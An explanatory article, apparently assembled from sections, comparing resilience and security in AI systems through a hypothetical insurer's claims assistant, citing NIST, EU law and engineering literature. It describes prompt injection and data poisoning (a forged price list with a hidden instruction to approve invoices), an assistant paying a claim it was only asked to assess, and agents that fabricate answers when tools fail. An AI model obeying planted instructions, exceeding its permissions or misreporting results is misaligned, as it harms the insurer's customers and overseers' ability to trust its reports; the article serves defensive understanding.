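# Resilience and security in AI systems: how the two differ and where they overlap

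## What resilience and security mean for an AI system

A resilient AI system keeps working through adverse events, loses function gradually and safely when it has to lose some, and returns to normal afterwards. A secure AI system is protected against attacks, and the people who run it can respond to an attack and recover from it.

Resilience and security overlap, since a good backup helps after both a flood and a ransomware attack. But a system can easily have one without the other. A customer-service model that runs in three data centres may keep working after losing any one of them, yet still reveal a stranger's records to a user who words the question cleverly enough. A model on an isolated machine in a locked room is very hard to attack, but it may be unavailable for a week if its only disk fails.

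Both ideas come from older branches of engineering, and much of the older advice still applies, but AI adds difficulties of its own. The *Executive Summary* (2023) of the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions training data that change over time, sometimes abruptly, with effects on the system that people struggle to understand. It also mentions complexity that makes failures hard to detect. Unlike a database that has lost a table, which usually produces an error message, a model that has gone wrong usually keeps producing fluent text.

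### The system, and what can happen to it

In the same summary, NIST describes an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues given objectives by producing outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, which then influence a real or virtual environment. The federal legal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, is almost the same but adds that humans define the objectives. Recent US documents call the same technology "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use that term (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). For now, the term keeps the old statutory meaning, so it does not imply anything about how capable a system is.

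These definitions centre on a machine. Resilience and security require a broader definition of an AI system, one that includes the model and its data, software, tools, operators and users. NIST itself calls AI systems "socio-technical", and what operators and users do often determines how an incident ends.

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI assistant to process customers' claims. The assistant runs on a language model that the insurer rents from an outside provider. For each new claim, a search program finds relevant passages in a store of policy terms, repair prices, past claims and correspondence, and adds them to the model's input. The assistant can also transfer money through a payment tool, which makes it an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting through tools. Human claims handlers give the assistant its tasks. For many claims, it only assesses the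 claim, and a handler decides whether to pay. Any numbers about the insurer are illustrative.

An adverse event is anything that disturbs the system's function or makes it cause harm, whether or not anyone intended it. An attack is a deliberate act by an adversary against the system or its information. Successful attacks are therefore adverse events, but so are accidents such as a burst pipe above the server room. Staff can't always tell whether an adverse event is an attack. If the assistant slows down, for example, the cause may be a surge of legitimate customers or someone flooding it with junk requests, and the symptoms may be identical for the first hour.

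### Reliability and robustness

Reliability and robustness are often confused with resilience. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, takes its definitions of both from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness. Reliability is a system's ability to "perform as required, without failure" over a given interval under given conditions. Robustness is its ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances".

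Reliability and robustness differ in the conditions under which a system has to perform well. Suppose the insurer requires the assistant's assessments to match an experienced handler's in 95 cases out of 100. The assistant is reliable if it meets that mark every month for a year on the usual claims for scratched cars and leaking dishwashers. If agreement falls to 80 in 100 as soon as claims for farm buildings and boats come in, it isn't robust, even though it still assesses cars as well as before.

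A system that can't maintain its performance may still be resilient, provided the loss is safe (the assistant passes the boats to a human, for example) and performance later recovers. NIST blurs the line between robustness and resilience a little, because it also expects a robust system to minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings. This is close to what engineers call graceful degradation, where a system loses some of its function safely instead of failing suddenly or dangerously.

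### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually divide what they protect into three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST does the same, and calls a system secure if it maintains all three through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use.

Confidentiality means that only authorized people can get at information. A thief has to copy a file to steal information from ordinary software, but may be able to get it from a model by asking questions. If the insurer trained a model on past injury claims, an outsider could submit a description of one person's accident many times, study how confident the outputs are, and infer whether that person's claim was among the training records without ever opening the database. Researchers call this membership inference.

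Integrity means that nobody alters information or the system without authority. For example, if a forged list of repair prices gets into the document store, the assistant overestimates the price of every bumper, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

Availability means that authorized people can use the system when they need it. An attacker might upload thousands of enormous claim files, which take the model so long to process that honest customers can't use it.

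The insurer can also lose any of these properties by accident. A handler may send a medical report to the wrong address, a faulty update may scramble the price list, or a power cut may make the system unavailable. So even when the insurer knows which property it lost, it still has to find out how. US law uses the same three properties. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), includes any occurrence that jeopardises one of them "without lawful authority".

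NIST's *AI Research*, on its page about security and resilience, describes some of the risks of AI systems as common or identical to those of other software. It also states that existing guidance can't fully deal with several kinds of attack on machine learning, including membership inference, attacks on availability, evasion (an input crafted so that the model misjudges it) and model extraction (rebuilding a model from its answers).

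Two attacks recur with systems like the claims assistant. Data poisoning means planting data that changes how a model or its retrieval store behaves, such as the forged price list. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and a customer's PDF as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to follow the instructions while treating the PDF only as content. One document can combine both attacks if it contains a false price, which poisons the store, and an instruction in white type to approve every invoice from a certain garage, which is a prompt injection.

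The terminology is still changing. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, a trade-press report, uses "prompt injection" more narrowly, for untrusted input that tricks an agent into expanding its own reach. NIST finished one taxonomy of attacks in March 2025 and had released a new draft by November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and includes a glossary. The new draft concentrates on agents, and NIST (2026) set a comment deadline of 18 December.

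### Fault, error, failure

The three properties describe what an adverse event damages. Engineers use a second set of terms to describe how the damage happens. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and colleagues, 2004) arranges these terms as a chain. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be its cause.

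"Error" has a narrower sense here than in everyday speech. A wrong payment is a failure, because it has already reached somebody outside.

The forged price list shows how a fault can lead to a failure. The fault is the list's presence in the store, where it may lie dormant for weeks until a claim comes in for that make of car. The search program then retrieves the list, the false price enters the model's input, and the draft assessment contains an inflated sum. The system is now in an erroneous state, although no customer has noticed anything. This becomes a failure for the insurer if the assistant sends the assessment out before a handler corrects the sum. The insurer can intervene at each stage by screening documents before they enter the store, checking drafts before they go out, and recovering money afterwards.

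Avižienis and colleagues put malicious faults into the same taxonomy as accidental ones, so an honest typing mistake in the price list would go through the same steps as the forgery. The first steps look alike, and only an inquiry into where the list came from can distinguish an accident from an attack. The chain also passes from one system to the next. When the model provider's servers go down, the outage is a failure for the provider and a fault for the insurer that depends on them. Whether the insurer's customers ever experience a failure depends on what the insurer has prepared. This is one reason to define a system's boundary precisely.

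Older software fits the chain better than AI does. Someone can usually specify what correct service is for a payroll program. But two good claims handlers may differ by a fifth when they assess a dented door, so somebody has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. The insurer needs to base this threshold on measurements taken when there is no disruption. Otherwise, it will have no definition of the normal function the system should return to.

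### Section 3.3 of the NIST framework

NIST lists "secure and resilient" as a single item among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Section 3.3 explains this item in two short paragraphs, which describe resilience differently.

NIST's first paragraph on resilience, adapted from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, describes AI systems and the ecosystems around them as resilient if they "withstand unexpected adverse events" or unexpected changes in their environment or use. They also count as resilient if they keep their "functions and structure" through internal and external change and can "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. The second paragraph instead defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event".

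One description of resilience concerns what happens during a disruptive event, and the other concerns what happens afterwards. If a claims assistant switches to a simple web form when its model goes down, and nobody ever switches it back, it meets the first description but not the second. An assistant that crashes completely and restarts in full working order an hour later roughly meets the second but not the first. An organisation that wants resilience presumably wants both, and it should test for them separately.

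NIST's definition makes more sense if "unexpected" refers to an event's timing and details. An insurer that has rehearsed for a provider outage expects one to happen some day. If that made the outage "expected", good planning would take it out of the scope of resilience, which can't be what NIST means.

Security also has two descriptions. The first is maintaining confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. The second is broader and covers protocols to "avoid, protect against, respond to, or recover from attacks". Recovery is therefore part of both resilience and security. NIST calls the two "related but distinct" and then writes that security "includes resilience", which leaves room for dispute over whether one concept contains the other. The OCC (2026), a US bank supervisor, lists operational resilience and cybersecurity as separate components.

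NIST says at the end of Section 3.3 that resilience goes beyond the provenance of data and includes unexpected or adversarial use of the model or data, including abuse and misuse. Readers may not expect this, because many people would look for misuse under security.

The two paragraphs in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* have very little legal force, because the framework is "intended for voluntary use". Its authority comes from how NIST developed it, over 18 months and with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government.

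The text is also under revision. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST's pages still carried a notice that a revised version was in progress, and no revised text appears to have come out since. Section 3.3 mentions none of these subjects, so the deletions alone would not change it. NIST could rewrite it for other reasons, and the two descriptions of resilience would be a fair place to start.

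### Five events at the insurer

Definitions this similar are easiest to tell apart by applying them to cases. Five things happen to the claims assistant, and only one is plainly an attack. This mix reflects the point in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions.

- The model provider has an outage. For several hours the assistant gets no output from the model, while claims keep arriving. Nobody has touched the insurer's data, and as far as anyone knows the provider has a technical problem and no intruder.
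- A storm changes the kind of claims that arrive. On Friday most of them concerned cars; on Monday they concern torn roofs and flooded cellars. The model, the documents and the software are the same as before, and no alarm goes off, but the assessments may be getting worse.
- A poisoned document enters the store. A fraudster attaches a forged price list to an otherwise ordinary claim, and the insurer's software files it with the genuine ones. Later assessments draw on it.
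- An employee uses the assistant to write fraudulent claims. She has a valid login and every right to open the program. The assistant works properly, and what it produces for her is a convincing account of water damage in a house that has always been dry.
- The assistant pays a claim that a handler asked it only to assess. There is no adversary and no hidden instruction, and every component is running. The assistant had access to the payment tool and used it. NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised financial transactions as one example of what they call a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target.

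## Whether resilience is part of security

The outage at the insurer's model provider tests NIST's statement that security "includes resilience", which implies that anything calling for resilience is also a security matter. The outage calls for resilience because the insurer has to keep serving its customers until the model comes back. But nobody attacked the system, so a security analyst would have nothing to investigate.

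Model theft shows that security isn't part of resilience either. A language model consists largely of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A thief who copies them can run the model on his own machines, without paying and without the provider's safeguards. This is a serious breach of confidentiality, though the original model still works as well as before. The provider has to find out how the thief got in and shut him out, but it doesn't have to restore the model's function.

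The outage counts against NIST's claim that security includes resilience. The theft is consistent with that claim, since NIST gives security a wider scope than resilience, but it rules out the idea that resilience includes security. Judging by these two cases, resilience and security overlap, and neither contains the other.

### Readings on which NIST would be right

Resilience would be part of security, as NIST says, if it meant only resilience to attacks. NIST's online glossary, which collects definitions from its publications, includes one definition this narrow. It comes from SP 800-30 Rev. 1, a guide to risk assessment, and covers a system's ability to keep operating "while under attack" and to recover quickly after a successful attack. Most of the other definitions are broader. The most common one, originally from a presidential directive, explicitly includes accidents and natural events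 as well as deliberate attacks.

The narrow reading also fits Section 3.3 badly. In a single sentence there, NIST defines resilience as the ability to recover from "an unexpected adverse event" and claims that security includes it. On the narrow reading, "resilience" would have to change meaning partway through that sentence.

A better argument for counting resilience as part of security starts from availability. Many security teams treat every loss of availability as their responsibility, whatever caused it. On this view, the outage is a security event, and so is a burst pipe that takes systems offline. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) gives this view some support, because its "Technology Infrastructure Resilience" category includes protection from environmental threats.

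The storm is harder to count as a security problem. When claims for torn roofs replace claims for cars, the assistant may assess them badly, but every file stays confidential and intact, and the assistant stays available. The insurer needs resilience to deal with this, either a model that copes with roofs or handlers who can take over. So even if security covers every loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, whatever the cause, it leaves out part of resilience. A definition that broad also no longer requires an attacker, and attackers are the main reason for treating security as a separate discipline.

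### What other definitions put inside what

European law mostly reverses NIST's order. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both demand resilience against performance disruptions. On that reading, resilience is the general aim, and cybersecurity secures the part of it that concerns attackers. Recital 76 of the Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), supports this reading by describing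 cybersecurity as a means of making AI systems resilient against malicious third parties.

The duty to be resilient to errors and faults is weaker than the duty to be resilient to attackers. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier draft that required resilience to errors and faults without qualification. Legislators later added "as possible" to that duty but not to the one on attackers, although the technical measures against attackers need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

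*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 15 of the EU AI Act as concerned with how systems behave under attempted interference, not with theft or copying of the model. This is mostly right, since copying a model's weights doesn't change its outputs. But paragraph 5 lists confidentiality attacks among the problems that technical measures must address "where appropriate", so the article doesn't entirely exclude theft.

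None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products. The claims assistant probably falls outside both groups, because the Act's entry on insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover.

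The same regulation links the AI Act to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. Under the new Article 42(3), which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This provision does not cover resilience to errors and faults. The "resilience" in the Cyber Resilience Act's title therefore means roughly what the AI Act calls cybersecurity.

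EU rules on critical entities, such as power and water companies, go furthest in the other direction. Their definition of resilience, as given in a collection by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, includes preventing incidents and protecting against them, as well as responding to them, absorbing their effects and recovering. Under this definition, a company's firewall would count as part of its resilience. The definition is close to NIST's list for security, but it refers to an "incident" instead of "attacks".

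NIST's later work on AI keeps recovery within security. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, preliminary draft, 16 December 2025) sets out three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The profile has no separate area for resilience, but includes it through the Cybersecurity Framework on which it builds, where "Recover" is one of six functions.

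SP 800-160 Vol. 2 Rev. 1 is NIST's guide for engineers who build systems that can "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" adverse conditions, stresses, attacks and compromises. NIST calls this ability cyber resiliency. It describes the field as a specialty that engineers apply together with resilience engineering and security engineering, and treats cyber resiliency as one part of an organisation's operational resilience. NIST's AI framework, by contrast, places resilience inside security.

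Dark Reading's *NIST Cyber Resiliency Framework Extended to Include Critical Infrastructure Controls* explains that engineers using the guide assume an attacker is already inside the system or will get in at some point. Intruders have stayed hidden for months or years, and in the worst case nobody ever finds them, so many of the recommended techniques don't depend on detection. One is non-persistence, which means keeping data or components only for a limited time and then replacing them from a clean source. The insurer could rebuild its document store every night from originals that its staff have checked. This would remove the forged price list even if nobody had noticed it, and it would also remove a list that a faulty update had scrambled.

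International standards tend to define resilience without mentioning who or what caused the problem. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international vocabulary for AI, defines it as the ability to recover an operational condition quickly after an incident. A draft general standard on systems resilience (ISO/IEC, 2024) defines it as the ability to provide required capability "when faced with adversity". A note adds that a system may have to do different things under adversity than in normal operation. If the insurer requires only that customers can submit claims during an outage, a plain web form could be enough under the general definition, but under the AI definition the insurer would still have to get the assistant working again.

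### Holling, Woods and the older ambiguity

Ecologists faced a similar ambiguity long before anyone applied the word "resilience" to AI. C. S. Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) distinguished stability, a system's ability to return to equilibrium, from resilience, its ability to absorb change and persist. One of his examples was the spruce budworm, an insect whose outbreaks kill large numbers of fir trees in the forests of eastern Canada. The numbers of insects and trees fluctuate widely, so the forest is unstable, but it remains the same kind of forest over centuries.

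Holling later called the two ideas engineering resilience and ecological resilience. Engineering resilience is how strongly a system resists disturbance near its equilibrium and how fast it returns there. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system. NIST's two descriptions follow this division fairly closely. "Return to normal function" is engineering resilience, while keeping "functions and structure" through change resembles ecological resilience.

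The difference between engineering and ecological resilience matters for NIST's claim about security. A return to normal can plausibly be the last stage of dealing with an attack, so engineering resilience fits easily into a security plan. Ecological resilience fits less well. If storms become common, the insurer may never return to handling mostly car claims. It may have to retrain its handlers and change its model to remain a working claims service in a different form, which would not normally be called recovery from an attack.

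David Woods, a resilience engineering researcher, identified four senses of "resilience" in his paper *Four Concepts for Resilience and the Implications for the Future of Resilience Engineering* (2015). They are rebound after a shock, robustness, a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it past its limits ("graceful extensibility"), and the ability to keep adapting over long periods as conditions change. The insurer rebounds if the assistant works again after the outage. It shows graceful extensibility if handlers from the motor department can take on roof claims at short notice, even though nobody planned for it.

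None of Woods's senses of resilience depends on whether anyone meant harm. Early computing didn't use intent to separate resilience from security either. Encyclopedia.pub quotes a 1976 definition in which a resilient system makes a "best-effort" to continue service and doesn't break down when a user does something he isn't supposed to do. The definition also lists protection against misuse as an attribute of resilience, along with error detection and reliability.

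### A grid of causes and times

The definitions differ mainly in which causes and which stages of an event they cover. The grid below separates these two questions. It follows from treating security as a matter of attacks, and resilience as coping with any adverse event once it happens. No standard contains this grid, and several of the definitions above contradict it.

| Cause | Before the event | During the event | After the event |
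|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Security | Security and resilience | Security and resilience |
| Not hostile | Neither (reliability and safety engineering, maintenance) | Resilience | Resilience |

Security covers the whole hostile row, and resilience covers the last two columns for every cause. They overlap in surviving attacks and recovering from them. The "Before" column is for measures that stop an event from happening. A backup doesn't belong in that column, even though the insurer has to make it in advance, because its purpose is to help afterwards.

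Some systems engineers would object to the first column. SEBoK's *System Resilience*, an article in an online reference work for the profession, counts avoiding adversity as an important means of resilience, along with withstanding it and recovering from it. If that is right, resilience covers the whole grid and security is one row of it. This usage is consistent but has a practical disadvantage, because an insurer with excellent locks and no backup could then claim to be quite resilient, and the word would no longer indicate what happens once the locks fail.

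The outage fits the grid well, in the lower row and the "during" and "after" columns. If an intruder turns out to have caused the outage, it moves up a row, but the insurer's first job is still to serve customers without the model.

The poisoned document belongs in the upper row. Screening documents before they enter the store is security alone. Keeping payments accurate while the forged list is in the store, and cleaning the store afterwards, are both security and resilience. The columns are less clear than the row, because the event could be said to start when the list arrived or when the first inflated assessment was made, perhaps weeks later. Engineers who follow SP 800-160 avoid this problem by assuming they are always in the "during" column.

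The storm poses the opposite problem. Its cause is plainly not hostile, but for the assistant the event has no sharp beginning and perhaps no end. The insurer can't wait for the event to end if roofs make up a third of its claims from now on.

The employee who writes fraudulent claims is hard to place for a different reason. She intends harm, which suggests the upper row, but she isn't attacking the system or its information, and the assistant works properly throughout. Misuse like this is hard to classify under any division based on hostile intent.

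The unrequested payment fits the grid worst of the five. It involved no adversary, so it falls in the lower row, but the system had nothing to withstand because the assistant itself did the damage. The obvious precaution is to block the payment tool whenever a handler asks only for an assessment. Limiting access is a standard security measure, yet here it belongs in the lower left cell, which the grid assigns to neither security nor resilience. An organisation that divided all its work between a security team and a resilience team might not assign this precaution to either.

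### One team or two

There are good practical reasons to treat resilience and security together, since the cause of an incident is often unknown at first. If the insurer had one team for attacks and another for accidents, someone would have to find out why the assistant was slow before anyone knew which team should respond. A single team could switch to the web form at once and look for the cause afterwards.

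An incident can also start as an accident and become an attack. SEBoK mentions that one incident may have several causes, such as a human error made while trying to recover from something else. Suppose the insurer's staff turn off a login check during the outage to get the web form running quickly, and a fraudster finds the form that evening. A team responsible only for accidents may not be looking for him.

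Backups, spare capacity, logs and rehearsals help with both attacks and accidental failures. If security and resilience have separate budgets, each team may expect the other to pay for these measures. A single budget also makes it easier to compare spending on prevention with spending on recovery.

In *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, Li and Zhu (2025) propose integrating security and resilience into "a single adaptive process", in which AI agents detect attacks, respond to them and learn from them. They argue that absolute security is neither achievable nor economically sustainable, so systems have to be able to absorb shocks and recover. This is a strong argument for including recovery from attacks in every security plan. But the disruptions they discuss come mostly from intelligent adversaries, so their argument gives little reason to treat an outage or a storm as a security problem.

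Full integration would also obscure differences in method. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), which divides safety from security by intent, illustrates this with a message that changes on its way to the recipient. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental damage but doesn't stop an adversary, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. In the insurer's case, a checksum would expose a price list scrambled by a faulty update, but not one altered by a fraudster who could also replace the checksum.

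Redundancy has a similar limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the insurer runs its software in two data centres, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of being down on a given day. Both will be down on only about 1 day in 10,000. But an attacker who finds a flaw in the software can exploit it in both centres at once, so the second centre adds almost no protection. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems*, therefore distinguish redundancy from diversity, which means using a different kind of backup so that it doesn't share the original's weakness. For the insurer, this could be a second model from another provider. It would cost more than a second copy of the same system because staff would have to test and maintain both models, and a manager who thinks only about accidents might not see why the cheaper copy isn't enough.

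A programme that merges security and resilience can also neglect failures that no attacker causes, because security teams look for intruders. A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, can show that the claims assistant keeps intruders out. It doesn't show what happens when the model provider goes down, or whether the assistant can price a roof. An insurer that treats "secure and resilient" as one checklist item could tick it after the penetration test alone.

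The insurer can avoid most of this by having one response team, one budget and two sets of tests. The security tests need an adversary who adapts to the defences. For the resilience tests, someone needs to switch off the model on an ordinary working day and time how long customers wait. Someone also needs to compare the assistant's assessments with an experienced handler's whenever the mix of claims changes.

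## Withstanding a disturbance and degrading gracefully

An insurer that switches off its model on an ordinary working day can count how many claims it processes in each hour until service is back to normal. On a graph, these counts form a performance curve, Q(t), which starts at the normal level, Q₀. The curve has an onset, when performance begins to fall, and a depth, which is how far it falls. It also has a duration, which is how long performance stays low, and finally a return to Q₀. The loss is the area between the normal level and the curve, from the onset to the full return:

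Loss = ∫ (Q₀ − Q(t)) dt

Suppose the insurer normally processes 200 claims an hour (all figures about the insurer are illustrative). The model provider has an outage, and a backup handles 120 claims an hour for three hours. Service then climbs steadily back to 200 over the next hour. The insurer falls 240 claims short in the first three hours, at 80 an hour, and another 40 short during the climb, as the hourly shortfall shrinks evenly from 80 to zero. The total shortfall is 280 claims. With no backup, the insurer would fall 600 claims short in the first three hours and another 100 short during the climb, for a total of 700.

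These claims form a backlog, because the customers still want an answer. If new claims keep arriving at 200 an hour and the insurer can process 220 an hour at full capacity, it needs 14 hours to clear a backlog of 280 and 35 hours to clear one of 700. Customers therefore keep waiting long after Q(t) has returned to normal.

A single figure for the loss also doesn't show the shape of the curve. In *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems*, an article on wireless networks, Bennis (2025) proposes two measures that depend on time. Recoverability is whether a system gets back above a required level within a set period, and durability is whether it keeps working for at least a set period. The backup prevents 60 per cent of the insurer's loss, but if the required level is 150 claims an hour, it only cuts the recovery time from about 3 hours 45 minutes to about 3 hours 22 minutes.

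So far Q has counted only throughput, but it should count correct decisions. Suppose the assistant decides 95% of claims correctly and the backup only 80%. The insurer then makes 190 correct decisions an hour in normal operation and 96 on the backup, and it loses 329 correct decisions over the whole outage. A different backup might process all 200 claims an hour and get half of them wrong. Throughput would not fall, but the insurer would send out 100 wrong decisions every hour. Counting correct decisions is still lenient, because a wrong decision lowers Q no more than a late one, and money that the insurer pays to the wrong person can be hard to get back. The insurer could subtract a penalty for each wrong decision.

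### Noticing that the claims have changed

An outage is easy to notice because the model returns nothing. The storm triggers no such signal, so the insurer has to check whether its claims are still within the range it tested the assistant on.

One way to detect a change in the claims is to compare each day's claims with those used in testing. If roofs made up 2 per cent of the test claims but 40 per cent of Monday's, an alarm can go off before anyone knows whether the assessments are wrong. This check is quick, but it misses changes within a familiar category, such as a shift from collision damage to hail damage on cars. It may also go off when the assistant handles the new claims well.

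The alternative is to check the decisions themselves, which requires knowing the right answers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that these answers are often late, expensive to obtain or never available. For a roof, the insurer may have to wait months for the builder's final invoice. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

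Organisations also lack agreed baselines for normal performance and thresholds for acting on a deviation. Their logs may be scattered across several systems, as the insurer's would be if the model provider, the search program and the payment tool each kept their own. Some workshop participants didn't know what they were supposed to do after detecting an anomaly. Rao and colleagues collected these problems from practitioners and the literature but did not measure how common each one is.

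The insurer can get some correct answers sooner by paying an experienced handler to assess a random sample of claims each day. Suppose the sample is 50 claims and the assistant's error rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent after the storm. An alarm set at six or more errors would catch the problem on about four in five days after the storm, and would go off falsely on about one in 26 normal days. A larger sample would do better but take more of the handler's time, which is scarce after a storm.

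### Abstaining on uncertain claims

Once the insurer knows that the assistant is outside its tested range, it can let the assistant abstain, which means passing on a claim without deciding it. To do this, the assistant needs a confidence score for each claim and a threshold below which it abstains.

After the storm, the assistant would decide 150 of 1,000 claims wrongly. If it abstains on the 300 it is least certain about, 42 errors remain among the other 700, so the error rate falls from 15 to 6 per cent. The 300 contain the other 108 errors, whereas a random 300 would contain about 45, so most of the reduction in errors comes from the confidence scores. Scores that worked well for cars may work badly for roofs, because a model can be confident about a kind of damage it has misread. The insurer therefore needs to check how well the scores rank storm claims.

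The insurer's staff can review only 200 of the 300 claims. If they take the least certain 200 and decide them correctly, the insurer makes 858 correct decisions that day, only 8 more than with no abstention. But wrong decisions fall from 150 to 42, and a measure of Q without a penalty for errors would miss almost all of this improvement.

That leaves 100 claims. If the insurer holds them and another 1,000 storm claims arrive every day, the queue reaches 1,000 after ten days. If it releases the assistant's decisions on them, it lets through as many as 36 more errors, assuming the scores rank the claims well. Telling reviewers to hurry may be the worst choice, because a reviewer who approves everything to clear the queue adds delay without removing errors. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people who monitor a system live may not keep up with its speed and complexity.

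The insurer should therefore set the threshold partly by the number of reviewers. It could also rank the queue by the sum at stake, or send an emergency payment for a tarpaulin straight away and do the full assessment later.

### Falling back, and why a second model may not help

Fixed rules, people or a second model can take over the claims that the assistant doesn't decide. Fixed rules are predictable but cover only simple cases, such as paying for a tarpaulin when the policy is valid and the house is in the storm area. People can handle almost any claim, but slowly. A second model keeps throughput high and works well in an outage if it comes from a different provider, whose servers will probably still be running.

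Engineers have long used spare components for a more ambitious purpose, hiding faults completely. Avižienis and colleagues, whose chain of fault, error and failure was described earlier, define fault tolerance as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults. In a classic design, three computers do the same calculation and the system uses the majority result. Users see no change when one computer fails, and Q(t) stays at Q₀.

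When a system can't fully withstand a disturbance, it can degrade gracefully, which means Q(t) falls to a level that the designers planned. Fault tolerance usually depends on a list of expected faults and a limit on how many can occur at once. Bennis gives the example of a network that can lose a certain number of nodes but fails if it loses more. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, treat fault tolerance as one part of resilience, alongside measures such as detecting anomalies and reconfiguring the system.

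Majority voting also relies on the components failing independently, and language models often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

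More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. After adjusting for accuracy and, on HuggingFace, for other shared features, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. A second provider therefore protects the insurer much better against an outage than against a storm.

Shared errors also weaken cross-checks. If two models both misjudge the same 50 roofs and give the same wrong answer for 60 per cent of them, a check that looks for disagreement misses 30. The exact figures may not carry over from exam questions to insurance claims, and Kim and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old. But they found that better models agreed more on errors, so there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent. For the storm, fixed rules and people are probably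 better fallbacks than another model, because they are less likely to make the same errors.

### Fewer permissions in degraded mode

A system in degraded mode is likely to make more mistakes, and the people who would normally catch them are busy. The insurer can limit the harm by reducing what the system is allowed to do. The backup model might read policies and draft assessments but have no access to the payment tool, or it might need a handler's approval for payments over $500.

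Retries need similar limits. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out that a timeout doesn't prove an operation failed. If the payment tool times out and the assistant tries again, the customer may get the money twice. The usual remedy is to give every payment a unique number, so the tool can recognize and ignore a repeated request.

Attackers may force a system into degraded mode. Suppose a fraudster learns that fixed rules pay small claims whenever the assistant is down. He can flood the assistant with junk files until the rules take over, then submit hundreds of claims for $490. Or he can send in so many strange claims that the review queue fills up, and hope that a tired handler approves a fraudulent one.

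If an insurer's payment system has looser checks in degraded mode than in normal operation, attackers have a reason to trigger that mode. But if degraded mode blocks every payment, anyone who wants to hurt the insurer can trigger it to stop payments. A daily limit on total payments in degraded mode is a reasonable compromise, as long as a person investigates any day on which the insurer reaches it.

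### How AI agents recover when a tool fails

Several studies from 2026 measure how well AI agents cope with disturbances during a task. Researchers give an agent a job that requires tools, deliberately make one tool fail, and compare the outcome with a known correct answer or with a run in which nothing failed.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. They used nine types of fault, such as timeouts, denied permissions and incomplete data, and collected 2,100 runs. The agents recovered and gave the right answer in 19 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In 6 to 26 per cent, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. In the rest, they degraded gracefully by reporting that they couldn't get the data or by giving no result, which the researchers call honest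 failure.

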